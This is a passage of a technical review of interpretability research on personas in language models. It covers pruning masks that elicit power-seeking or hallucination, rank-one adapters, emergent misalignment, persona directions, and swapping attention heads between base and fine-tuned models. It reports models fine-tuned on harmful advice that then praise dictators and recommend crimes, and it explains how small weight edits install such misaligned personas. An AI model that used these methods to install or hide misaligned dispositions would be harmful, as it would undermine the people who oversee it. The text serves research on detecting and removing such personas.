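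Ye and colleagues call their second-order variant Sparse, but the version they describe keeps only the diagonal of $X^{\top}X$. Sun and colleagues show that when $\lambda$ is zero, this score is the square of Wanda's, so both rank weights the same way. The Sparse and Wanda variants should therefore produce nearly the same masks, yet their results differ widely. The implementation notes mention SparseGPT pruning in blocks of 128 columns, so the code may do more than the formula. If it also adjusts the weights it keeps, the result is more than a mask, and the claim that the persona was already in the original weights becomes weaker.

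### Contrastive masks for opposite personas

For opposites such as power-seeking and power-rejecting, Ye and colleagues replace the mean input with the difference between the two personas:

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j^{+}-\mu_j^{-}}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^{+}+\sigma_j^{-}}+\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $\mu_j^{+}$ and $\mu_j^{-}$ are the mean inputs under the two personas, $\sigma_j^{+}$ and $\sigma_j^{-}$ are the input variances, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The function $\phi$ turns negative differences into zero or a small positive number. The contrastive version of Sparse compares the two personas' normalised scores instead and assigns each weight to the persona with the higher score.

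This score can discard weights that the model needs for any text. Input 4 in the table is large and equal for both personas. If $\phi$ maps a zero difference to zero, the weights on this input score zero, even though both ordinary masks keep its weight in row 1. With a smoother $\phi$, such weights are ranked by their size alone. Sun and colleagues found that pruning by size alone does more damage than Wanda. At 60% sparsity, it raised the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.57 to 11.23, while Wanda raised it to 7.75.

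The two contrastive masks share no weights because the procedure selects the weights for "seek" first and excludes them from the mask for "reject". The lack of overlap is therefore not evidence that the model itself uses separate weights for opposite personas.

### Scores on two-way questions

In one test, the model chooses between two answers to each question, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The table gives the share of questions on which Llama-2-13B chose the answer that fits the persona.

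| | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 45.5% | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Wanda | 51.5% | 54.5% | 89.0% |
| Sparse | 52.0% | 58.5% | 84.5% |
| Wanda, contrastive | 54.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| Sparse, contrastive | 56.5% | 64.5% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

The best mask for power-seeking scores only 6.5 points above the 50% expected from guessing. All the scores are multiples of 0.5%, which fits a test of 200 questions, and on a test of that size a model that guesses would usually score between 43% and 57%. The same method reached 60.5% on Llama-3-8B and 58.0% on Qwen2.5-14B, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. The results for wealth-seeking and hallucination are much clearer.

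The gain over prompting is less impressive than it looks. A mask that made the model choose at random would raise the power-seeking score from 41% to 50%, nine of the 15.5 points gained. Prompting also seems to have been tested on a model without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow prompts, which would put it at a disadvantage. The pruning scores for wealth-seeking match those that Ye and colleagues report elsewhere for Llama-2-13B without this training. Their baselines also don't include a mask made from neutral text, which would show how much of the change comes from pruning in general.

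In a second test, the model picks the line a fictional character would say. On *Friends*, Sparse raised the accuracy of Llama-2-13B from 18.4% to 41.8%. But the prompt scores for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places on all five works tested, so at least one set is probably a copying error. On *The Big Bang Theory*, the prompt score of 29.55% matches 13 correct answers out of 44, but three of the four pruning scores don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 44. These comparisons need to be rerun before anyone relies on them.

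### Switching between sixteen personality types

Ye and colleagues also built a mask for each of the sixteen Myers-Briggs types. A type combines four letters: introverted or extraverted (I/E), intuitive or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and judging or perceiving (J/P). They note that the questionnaire isn't a validated psychological test. It also measures only what a model reports about itself.

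With Wanda, the success rate on Llama-2-13B peaked at 68.75% at a sparsity of 0.4 and fell to 43.75% at 0.6. With Sparse, it peaked at 75% at a sparsity of 0.6. If each type counts once, these rates correspond to 11, 7 and 12 of the 16 types, so the two best results differ by one type. Ye and colleagues used one random seed and chose the best sparsity using the same test that measured success. Pruning the MLP matrices less heavily, at a sparsity of 0.3, raised Wanda's success from seven types to nine.

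The masks seem to carry some information about individual traits. A mask that combined the top 70% of the introversion subnetwork with the top 30% of the thinking subnetwork raised the introversion score from 5 to 8 and the thinking score from 8 to 10. The judging and perceiving scores stayed the same.

Some switches failed, with the model often ending up as INFP when the target was INFJ and confusing ISTJ with ESTJ. Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to N/S and J/P, the two dimensions on which the masks differ least. That fits the first failure, since INFJ and INFP differ only in J/P, but not the second, since ISTJ and ESTJ differ only in I/E, the dimension on which the masks differ most. In the last layer, activations for the failing pairs had cosine similarities of 0.988 and 0.973, but the comparison includes no successful pair, so it isn't clear that high similarity causes the failures.

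### Restoring one matrix at a time

To test whether the deletions cause the persona, Ye and colleagues applied the INFP mask to Llama-3-8B, which answers as an ENFJ when unmasked. They then restored the deleted weights one matrix at a time. If restoring a matrix weakens the persona, the deletions in that matrix were helping to produce it. The table gives the questionnaire score for each INFP letter minus the score for its opposite, so a negative number means the opposite letter scored higher.

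| | I over E | N over S | F over T | P over J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFP mask on every matrix | 10 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Attention query matrix restored, layer 0 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| MLP gate matrix restored, layer 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −7 |
| MLP output matrix restored, layer 25 | 6 | 10 | 12 | −1 |

Restoring the gate matrix in layer 3 switched the model from perceiving back to judging and weakened its other three preferences. Restoring the gate matrix in layer 25 mainly affected the judging–perceiving dimension. Most attention matrices had a negligible effect when restored.

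This is the study's best causal evidence, and it suggests that several MLP matrices contribute to the persona. But an MLP matrix in this model has 3.5 times as many weights as a query matrix, so at a sparsity of 0.6, restoring the gate matrix brings back about 35 million weights, compared with 10 million for the query matrix. Any large restoration might pull the model back towards its usual answers, so a fair control would restore the same number of random weights from other MLP matrices.

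### The size of the subnetwork and the size of the difference

At a sparsity of 0.6, the subnetwork keeps 40% of the weights in the pruned matrices, or about 5 billion in Llama-2-13B. Masks for opposite traits differ in only 1.34% of their entries for I/E, 1.08% for F/T, 0.76% for J/P and 0.75% for N/S, which is roughly 95 to 170 million weights in this model. These percentages appear to come from Wanda masks at 0.6 sparsity, the setting in which only seven of the sixteen switches worked.

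The edit deletes nearly 8 billion weights, so the 5 billion that remain are not an installing set. Neither the set of deleted weights nor the set of differing entries is probably minimal, because restoring one weight among millions would almost certainly not change the persona. The experimenters also chose the sparsity, and Wanda worked better when it deleted fewer weights.

The entries that differ between the introvert and extravert masks are the more promising place to look for a small set. By definition, exchanging them turns one subnetwork into the other, so if both subnetworks show their personas, these entries are enough to switch between them. This doesn't show that the same entries would work in the whole model, where the other weights are still present.

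A simple test of this would be to take the unpruned model, delete only the weights that the introvert mask deletes and the extravert mask keeps, and repeat the questionnaire. These weights make up 0.67% of entries, half of the 1.34% where the two masks differ, because both masks keep the same number of weights in each row. If the model became as introverted as it does under the full introvert mask, the edit could be about ninety times smaller, and a greedy search could try to reduce it further. If nothing changed, the differing entries would matter only in a network that has already lost most of its weights.

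The test needs two controls. One deletes the same number of weights from the same rows, chosen at random from those with scores near the cut-off. The other compares two introvert masks made from different samples of introverted text. If those two masks also differ in about 1% of their entries, the difference between the introvert and extravert masks may be mostly sampling noise. Ye and colleagues used only one seed, so they can't rule this out.

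Another of their measurements is hard to reconcile with such small differences. Two masks that each keep 40% of the weights and differ in 1.34% of entries have a Jaccard overlap of 0.97, meaning that 97% of the weights kept by at least one mask are kept by both. For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, which are similar personas, the reported overlap under Wanda is only 0.40, compared with 0.25 for two random masks of that size. Either the two studies of overlap measure different things, or the masks depend heavily on the kind of calibration text.

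### Masks learned by gradient descent

A one-pass score estimates how much a weight contributes to its own matrix's output, without checking what the model finally writes. A learned mask uses the model's answers instead. In its general form, training leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed and adjusts only the mask $m$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\theta\odot m}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})\big] + \lambda\sum_i m_i$$

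The first term is low when the masked model assigns high probability to answers in the persona's voice. The second term adds a penalty for each component the mask keeps, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller set. In the example with weights 5, −5 and 1, training would drop the first two because they increase the penalty without improving the output.

Gradient descent can't directly adjust a mask entry that is either 0 or 1. Some methods let entries take values in between during training. Others use a straight-through estimator, which runs the model with zeros and ones but updates a score behind each entry as if the entry changed smoothly with the score. A dropped component can return if its score rises. *SafeSeek* (2026) also learns masks over a model's components and finds that training fails without this estimator.

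*Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026) learns one mask entry for each MLP neuron with a straight-through estimator, and fixes the number of neurons to keep instead of using a penalty. It trains on ordinary instructions whose answers a larger model has rewritten in the persona's voice. The persona description stays in the prompt throughout, so the mask preserves the model's ability to play the role rather than installing the persona.

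When Kim and colleagues removed a quarter of the MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-3B, its role-play score on one benchmark fell only from 83.4 to 81.2, but when they removed half, it fell to 52.8. The persona text also matters. On a second benchmark, masks trained on rewritten answers to selected questions scored 80.2, compared with 32.5 for masks trained on ordinary answers to unselected questions. Ye and colleagues' study has no such comparison.

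Separate masks worked better than one mask for ten personas, and Kim and colleagues conclude from this that each persona needs its own subnetwork. But a separate mask can use all its neurons for one persona, so it would probably work better even if the personas shared most of their neurons. The masks were also more alike for personas with similar descriptions (a correlation of 0.65). The pattern of overlap between personas was almost the same with a different random seed, but this doesn't show how many neurons two masks for the same persona share.

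Learning a mask takes more computation than scoring the weights in one pass. Its success is also weaker evidence that the persona was already in the model, because choosing which components to delete so that the model gives certain answers is itself a form of training. If ordinary training has spread a persona over millions of weights, no mask can isolate it in a few, which is one reason to train models with few nonzero weights from the start.

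### Damage that benchmarks may miss

Ye and colleagues report that pruning barely affects general ability. Llama-3-8B scored 37.8% on MMLU before pruning, 36.9% after pruning with Wanda and 36.2% with Sparse. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, its score fell from 67.5% to 66.8% with Wanda and 65.3% with Sparse.

The MMLU score for the unpruned model is suspiciously low. Random guessing would score 25%, and Sun and colleagues measured 52.1% for the older and slightly smaller Llama-2-7B, using five worked examples in the prompt. When they removed half of that model's weights with Wanda, its score fell by 12.8 points. If a test setup understates the unpruned model's ability, pruning has little room to lower the score. The reported results also cover only the ordinary masks, although contrastive masks are more likely to discard weights that the model needs for all text.

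Lambert objects that pruning this heavily could harm fluency, factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks don't reveal. Results from Kim and colleagues show that this can happen. LLM-Pruner, a general pruning method, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, only from 0.76 to 0.72, but it lowered the model's role-play score from 83.4 to 48.4.

A persona questionnaire can also miss damage to the model. When Ye and colleagues raised the sparsity from 60% to 80%, success with Sparse declined only slightly. At 80% sparsity, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 100 for Llama-2-13B pruned with SparseGPT, compared with 4.57 for the unpruned model. They calibrated the pruning on general web text, so a mask made from persona text may behave differently. But a model that predicts text this badly might still pick the expected questionnaire answers,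 so tests of a subnetwork should include coherence scores on free text.

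## Small weight updates that install a persona

Ye and colleagues' masks bring out a persona by deleting billions of weights. Fine-tuning can install one with a LoRA adapter that has only tens of thousands of parameters. Most experiments on the minimum size of such an update use emergent misalignment, because its persona is easy to recognise and appears without a persona prompt.

### Emergent misalignment and its model organisms

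Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

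The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* puts the original figure at roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In most of these studies, an answer counts as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

Turner and colleagues then built model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to show the effect clearly enough for experiments. They fine-tuned these models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, the same three subjects Haseeb and Tahir used. This advice is openly harmful, whereas the insecure code contains no statement of harmful intent.

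The original contrast between insecure code and the supposedly harmless version presented as teaching material doesn't hold in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

### How low the rank can go

The smallest update that researchers have tried is a single rank-one adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated Turner and colleagues' single-adapter experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the risky financial advice. They sampled fifty answers to each of eight harmless questions at regular points in training, and misaligned answers rose sharply once training on the risky advice began. One adapter is therefore sometimes enough to install the persona. Rao and colleagues plot the rates but don't list them.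 They also don't state which layer holds the adapter, so we can't tell from their result whether the choice of layer matters.

They also found that the effect depends on details of the training text. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model permanently, even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the quick recovery disappeared, and more risky training made the model misaligned again. A small adapter can evidently learn surface features such as length along with the persona, so comparisons between adapters of different sizes should hold those features fixed.

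*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compares weight updates of several ranks by training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. It counts incoherent answers as not misaligned.

| Rank of the adapters | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
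| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

Training all the weights on the same data gave a misalignment rate of only 0.3%, so the smallest update produced the most misalignment. According to the paper, a rank-one update has too little freedom to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing persona that writes such code. Larger updates can learn the skill itself, and the share of insecure code did rise with rank, though unevenly, from 1.4% to 5.4%.

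This explanation probably doesn't cover every case. Low rank isn't always enough to produce a broad persona, since training the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models of the same family on insecure code gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. It isn't necessary either, since training all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice gave about 22% misaligned answers.

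The rank-one update here is also larger than the one in Rao and colleagues' experiment, because the recipe puts an adapter on every linear layer. In Qwen2.5-7B that would be seven matrices in each of 28 transformer layers, or 196 adapters with about 2.5 million parameters in total. A single rank-one adapter on one MLP output matrix has less than 1% as many.

### What a rank-one update does

Let $x$ be the list of neuron activations in one MLP at one token, and $W$ the matrix that turns them into the MLP's output. A rank-one update adds the product of two vectors, $b$ and $a$:

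$$(W + b\,a^{\top})\,x = Wx + (a^{\top}x)\,b$$

The adapter adds a fixed vector $b$ to the layer's output, scaled by the number $a^{\top}x$, which measures how strongly the activations $x$ match $a$. In Qwen2.5-7B, $a$ has 18,944 entries, one per neuron, and $b$ has 3,584, so the adapter has 22,528 numbers in total.

In a small example with three neurons, suppose $a = (1, -1, 0)$ and $b = (3, 1)$.

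| Neuron activations $x$ | Match $a^{\top}x$ | Vector added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 1) | 1.5 | (4.5, 1.5) |
| (1, 1, 4) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 2, 1) | −1.5 | (−4.5, −1.5) |

The update strengthens the signal along $b$ on the first text, leaves it unchanged on the second and weakens it on the third. The large entries of $a$ also show which existing neurons trigger this change.

Steering is the special case of a rank-one adapter that adds the same vector at every token, so 3,584 bias values are enough to store it. The adapter's other 18,944 numbers determine how much of the vector to add at each token. Training can set them so that the adapter leaves some text alone, which steering can't do.

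Installing a persona therefore requires supplying very few numbers. Even 3,584 may be more than necessary, since some entries of $b$ might not matter. An experimenter could set the smallest entries of $a$ and $b$ to zero, a few at a time, and retest the model after each step until the persona fades.

But a small weight update doesn't show which components carry out the persona. The vector $b$ enters the residual stream at only one layer, and heads and neurons in later layers have to read it and turn it into harmful advice. It might act through a few heads or through thousands. Researchers look for these components by swapping activations between the original and the fine-tuned model.

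### Removing a persona direction from the weights

Taking a direction out of the weights requires editing far more of the model. Let $\hat v$ be the persona vector scaled to length one. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

$$W \leftarrow (I-\hat v\hat v^{\top})\,W \;=\; W - \hat v\,(\hat v^{\top}W)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix can then no longer write anything along $\hat v$. Any unedited matrix could still put the signal back, so the edit has to cover the token embeddings and the attention and MLP output matrices of every layer, which makes 57 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. If none of them writes along $\hat v$, the residual stream never has any component in that direction.

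The right-hand side of the formula is again a rank-one update, with $b=-\hat v$ and $a=W^{\top}\hat v$. The experimenter supplies only the 3,584 numbers in $\hat v$, as in steering, and the existing weights determine the rest. But the edit can change about 2.3 billion weights in the attention and MLP matrices alone. Removing a persona this way therefore requires the experimenter to supply as many numbers as installing one by changing a bias, but it can change hundreds of thousands of times more weights.

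Using one $\hat v$ for the whole network also assumes that the persona has the same direction in every layer. Izawa and colleagues found that the direction changes through the early layers and turns sharply at one attention output. Projecting the later direction out of the early matrices might therefore remove something unrelated to the persona and leave the persona's early signal intact.

Nadaf tried and failed to edit emergent misalignment out of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after training. One attempt subtracted the part of the fine-tuning weight change that lay along the persona direction. That part was only 0.3% of the whole change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment. This suggests that fine-tuning can install a persona while writing little along this direction, perhaps by triggering components that write along it later.

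Weight changes measured in the larger model are compatible with this reading. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* finds that when Qwen2.5-32B is fine-tuned on insecure code, the adapters' weight change lies along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as along a random one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that can still be a small share of the whole change.

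In another attempt, Nadaf projected the persona directions out of matrices that write to the residual stream, then injected the persona at increasing strength. Misalignment returned at the same injection strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the persona signal extracted afterwards lay within the directions the edit was supposed to remove. If every writing matrix had lost those directions, no signal could have remained there, so the edit probably left the model some way to write to them.

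The return of misalignment after the vector is injected is weaker evidence that the projection failed than it seems. The injected vector enters the residual stream directly, so edits to the matrices that write to the stream can't block it. The test shows that later layers still respond to the persona signal, and even a perfect projection of those matrices wouldn't change that response.

Removing the directions from the activations during generation works better, but it cut misalignment in Nadaf's fine-tuned model by only 36%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

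### Shared and domain-specific directions

If different fine-tunes install the same persona direction, one small edit might control them all. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a shared direction. They reported cosine similarities above 0.8 between the misalignment directions that models learned from different datasets, according to *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026).

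Nadaf found much the same in the three published model organisms. After Nadaf removed the activation changes that any fine-tuning would cause, the remaining changes had a similarity of 0.90 across the three models, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Training on financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and training on medical advice did the same for financial questions, but to a lesser extent.

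Raw cosine similarities can exaggerate how much two directions share, though. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compares the persona direction in a base model with the one in its instruction-tuned version. Their cosine similarity is about 0.80, but only 0.31 after rescaling the space to correct for the uneven variation, so the directions overlap only partly.

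Bakman and colleagues found almost no overlap in a different kind of fine-tune. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers appropriate in context, such as advice to researchers to keep their data so that others can reproduce the work. The models then gave similar advice where it was inappropriate, for instance about app users' private data. The rate of misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. The rate stayed at 2% or below on the eight questions researchers use to test for emergent misalignment.

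Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. They repeated the experiment for equality between men and women, using training text on animal breeding, and for physical safety, using descriptions of dangerous acts. For each domain, they computed a misalignment vector from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Steering the original model with these vectors produced more misaligned answers than steering it with a random vector, but the vectors for the three domains were nearly orthogonal.

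The training data most likely explains the disagreement. Bad advice about medicine, money and sports always comes from an adviser who doesn't care about harm, so strengthening one persona helps with all three. Choosing animals by sex, keeping research data and describing dangerous jumps have little in common, and none of them suggests a bad character, so fine-tuning can teach each habit without a general persona.

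Differences in measurement may also contribute. Bakman and colleagues derive each vector from questions about its own domain, and they average the similarities over all layers, including any where the vectors carry little of the behaviour. Their models are also smaller than Nadaf's. It would be fairer to install both kinds of behaviour in one model, then compare the vectors at the same layer after the rescaling.

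The formula for a rank-one update could explain both results. The update pushes the model along the same $b$ for every question that matches $a$, so $a$ determines how widely the new behaviour spreads and $b$ determines what it is. In emergent misalignment, $b$ would represent a general disposition and $a$ would match almost any question. In context confusion, $b$ would represent one habit and $a$ would match the training questions and similar ones.

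Bakman and colleagues similarly argue that a weight change of any rank produces similar shifts when applied to similar inputs. Their training and test questions had similar activations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar directions. When they made the activations less similar during training, misalignment fell in most cases. The models still learned most of the training data, but they learned it less well than without the intervention, and this may explain part of the drop.

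Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in emergent misalignment too, activation shifts on training questions overlap moderately to highly with those on test questions. Questions with more similar activations tended to have more similar shifts. Overlapping shifts alone therefore can't distinguish a general persona from a misplaced habit, so an experimenter also has to test the model on questions unlike the training data.

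### Adding and subtracting weight updates

If an update is a matrix added to the weights, an experimenter can scale it, reverse it or combine it with others. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced this idea, defining a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding or subtracting these vectors changes the model's behaviour.

The difference between two fine-tuned models can be more specific. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, compare the weights of models trained on contrasting writing styles and build the difference into a base model at a chosen strength. In its simplest form, the edit is

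$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\,(\theta^{+}-\theta^{-})$$

with $\theta$ the base weights, $\theta^{+}$ and $\theta^{-}$ the weights of the two fine-tuned models, and $\lambda$ the strength. Whatever both rounds of training have in common cancels out, as the shared content does in a persona vector.

Adapters for personality traits can be scaled and combined in the same way. Researchers trained ten for Llama-3.1-8B, one each for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, and each adapter affected its own trait more than the others. Multiplying an adapter by a negative number reversed its effect. Combining an adapter for high extraversion with one for low conscientiousness brought each of those traits to about the level its own adapter had produced alone, although some of the other traits changed less predictably. The adapters had rank 64, but reducing the rank to as low as one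 preserved most of the effect.

Part of that effect was unrelated to the intended trait. A control adapter was trained by the same procedure to leave all five traits unchanged. It still changed how often the model apologised for mistakes it hadn't made, almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Anyone searching a trait adapter for a small set of important numbers should subtract such a control first, or the set may reflect the training procedure instead of the trait.

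Within one matrix, two rank-one updates simply add up:

$$(W + b_1a_1^{\top} + b_2a_2^{\top})\,x = Wx + (a_1^{\top}x)\,b_1 + (a_2^{\top}x)\,b_2$$

Later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum, so the behaviours needn't add. Nadaf summed four adapters, each trained on bad advice about a different subject. The sum raised the probability of misaligned answers less than each of three of the adapters did alone. But training on harmless data raised this probability almost as much as training on harmful data did, so the probability is a poor guide to how the model would behave. The trait adapters, which the researchers tested on text the model wrote, are better evidence that combining updates can work.

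### Why so small an update can be enough

A rank-one update can't hold much new information, so it probably relies on a persona that the model already has. To see how early personas form, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate weights. A model doesn't follow system prompts during pretraining, so they described a character called Alex, who was evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous, and had the model continue the text. Before steering with each vector, they scaled it to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's average length at that layer, so a long vector had no advantage.

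Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from ordinary text. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent answers. Vectors from early checkpoints steered the finished chat model, although the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining. So later training refines the directions substantially but doesn't replace them.

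Personas formed at different rates. The vector for evil had close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the vector for humour still had barely any effect at the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors existed at the first published checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on that model's chat version.

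Nadaf gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning uses what the model already contains. Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having it read the same answers attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. With these directions added at three layers, and still without harmful training, up to 45.4% of the model's answers were misaligned and at least 98% remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. If the same vector is added at every token, the edit amounts to 15,360 bias values.

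Nadaf also removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, compared with 27.5% when random directions were removed. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions matter only for the broad persona. Removing them may have prevented the model from learning to give harmful advice on any subject.

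The model's state before fine-tuning also affects which questions bring out the persona. Zhang and colleagues could predict a model's alignment scores on individual questions after harmful fine-tuning from the activations those questions produced before it, even in a model that had only been pretrained. The prediction doesn't identify which components cause the differences, but it fits the view that fine-tuning strengthens a disposition that already varies from question to question.

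None of these studies tests whether a rank-one update needs an existing persona. An experimenter could train adapters of the same size on dispositions the model can already adopt when prompted and on invented ones it can't. If the invented dispositions require a higher rank or more examples, that would be good evidence that small updates work by triggering existing personas. The results for OLMo-3-7B suggest a similar comparison within one model, since a rank-one adapter should install evil more easily than humour at the end of pretraining.

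## Locating a fine-tuned persona by swapping activations between two models

A rank-one adapter changes a single matrix, and other parts of the network must turn that change into bad advice. To find those parts, researchers run the same text through the original and fine-tuned models. They copy one component's output from one model into the other and measure how the answers change.

### How a swap works

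Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two texts. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced a version that uses one text and two models. Let $M$ be the fine-tuned model and $B$ the base model, which in most of this section means the chat model from which the harmful fine-tuning started. Write $c^{M}_{\ell,i}$ and $c^{B}_{\ell,i}$ for what head $i$ of layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream in each model. The experimenter can copy in either direction:

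$$\text{removal: } c^{M}_{\ell,i}\leftarrow c^{B}_{\ell,i} \qquad\qquad \text{installation: } c^{B}_{\ell,i}\leftarrow c^{M}_{\ell,i}$$

In a removal test, the fine-tuned model generates the answer, but the experimenter replaces the chosen heads' outputs with those of the same heads in the base model. Both models process the same text, including each new token of the answer, so the experimenter has to run them at the same time.

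Copying activations between models makes sense only if a component does a similar job in both. Two networks that start from different random weights may learn the same skill in different heads, and may use different directions in the residual stream for the same signal. A head's output copied from one network would then act as noise in the other. A LoRA fine-tune largely avoids this problem because the original weights stay frozen and the adapters add a fairly small change to them.

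The weights may not have to be frozen, however. Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. Certain heads fetch the object's name, and copying their outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the same level. This worked for both a LoRA fine-tune and one that changed all the weights, so starting from the same base model was enough. The result might not apply to personas, because tracking objects is a skill.

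Swapping activations shows where a difference between the models passes through, which may not be where training created it. Suppose an adapter in layer 5 writes a new signal into the residual stream and a head in layer 15 passes it on. Fine-tuning didn't change the head's weights, but its output differs between the two models because its input does. Replacing that output with the original model's could therefore remove the persona.

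### Three heads that recur in three fine-tunes

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether different harmful fine-tunes depend on the same attention heads. They fine-tuned medical, finance and sports versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices. On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned.

To rank the heads, they first calculated a misalignment direction $\hat v$ for each model and layer. They built it like a persona vector, from 50 prompts that each had one aligned and one misaligned answer, and scaled it to length one.

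They then looked for a layer where fine-tuning had clearly moved the model along this direction. At the last token of the prompt in layer 23, the cosine similarity with the direction was 0.07 to 0.09 higher in the fine-tuned models than in the base model. Steering along the direction at this layer produced more misaligned answers. In the sports model, for example, the number rose from 30 to 48 out of 80.

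Layers 0 to 22 contain 368 heads. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of each head $H$ from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one at a time, and scored it by

$$R(H)=\cos\!\big(h^{B\leftarrow H},\hat v\big)-\cos\!\big(h^{B},\hat v\big)$$

where $h^{B}$ is the base model's residual stream at the last prompt token in layer 23, and $h^{B\leftarrow H}$ is the same vector after the copy. A head scores highly if its fine-tuned output moves the base model towards misalignment. They kept the top five heads for each fine-tune.

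| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five heads (layer.head) | 21.4, 21.1, 20.8, 17.3, 18.3 | 21.1, 21.4, 19.13, 18.3, 22.3 | 21.1, 21.4, 18.3, 18.0, 21.3 |
| Misaligned answers before and after replacing the five heads | 38.9%, 22.9% | 50.7%, 12.5% | 41.7%, 11.1% |
| Share of misaligned answers removed | 41% | 75% | 73% |
| Gap in layer 23 between base and fine-tuned model | 0.0761 | 0.0867 | 0.0731 |
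| Part of the gap closed by copying the five heads into the base | 0.0164 (22%) | 0.0420 (48%) | 0.0380 (52%) |

Heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 are on all three lists. All the listed heads lie in layers 17 to 22, which have 96 heads in total. If each list were a random draw of five from those 96, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.01, so the overlap of three is very unlikely to be chance.

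A shared misalignment mechanism is one explanation, but the models also started from the same weights and used the same training recipe and random seed. Almost any fine-tune of this model may have a large effect on layer 23 through heads 21.1 and 21.4. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on harmless medical advice. When they gave it the base model's output at the medical model's five heads, its preferences between answers barely changed. But they did not report which heads would rank highest in that model. If the same three did, their recurrence would be much weaker evidence of a misalignment mechanism.

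The removal results come from nine test prompts with sixteen answers each. In every fine-tune, removing the selected heads worked better than removing any of ten random groups of five heads. Scores on thirty elementary maths questions changed by at most one question, but this test would reveal only severe damage, not a modest loss of ability.

Copying the five heads' outputs into the base model is an installation test, but Haseeb and Tahir measured only its effect on the direction in layer 23. The heads closed 22%, 48% and 52% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models, compared with 3% to 5% for one random group of heads in each model. So about half or more of the difference reached layer 23 by other routes, such as MLPs and lower-ranked heads. Nobody knows whether a base model with these five outputs would write a misaligned answer.

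### Swapping heads between fine-tunes

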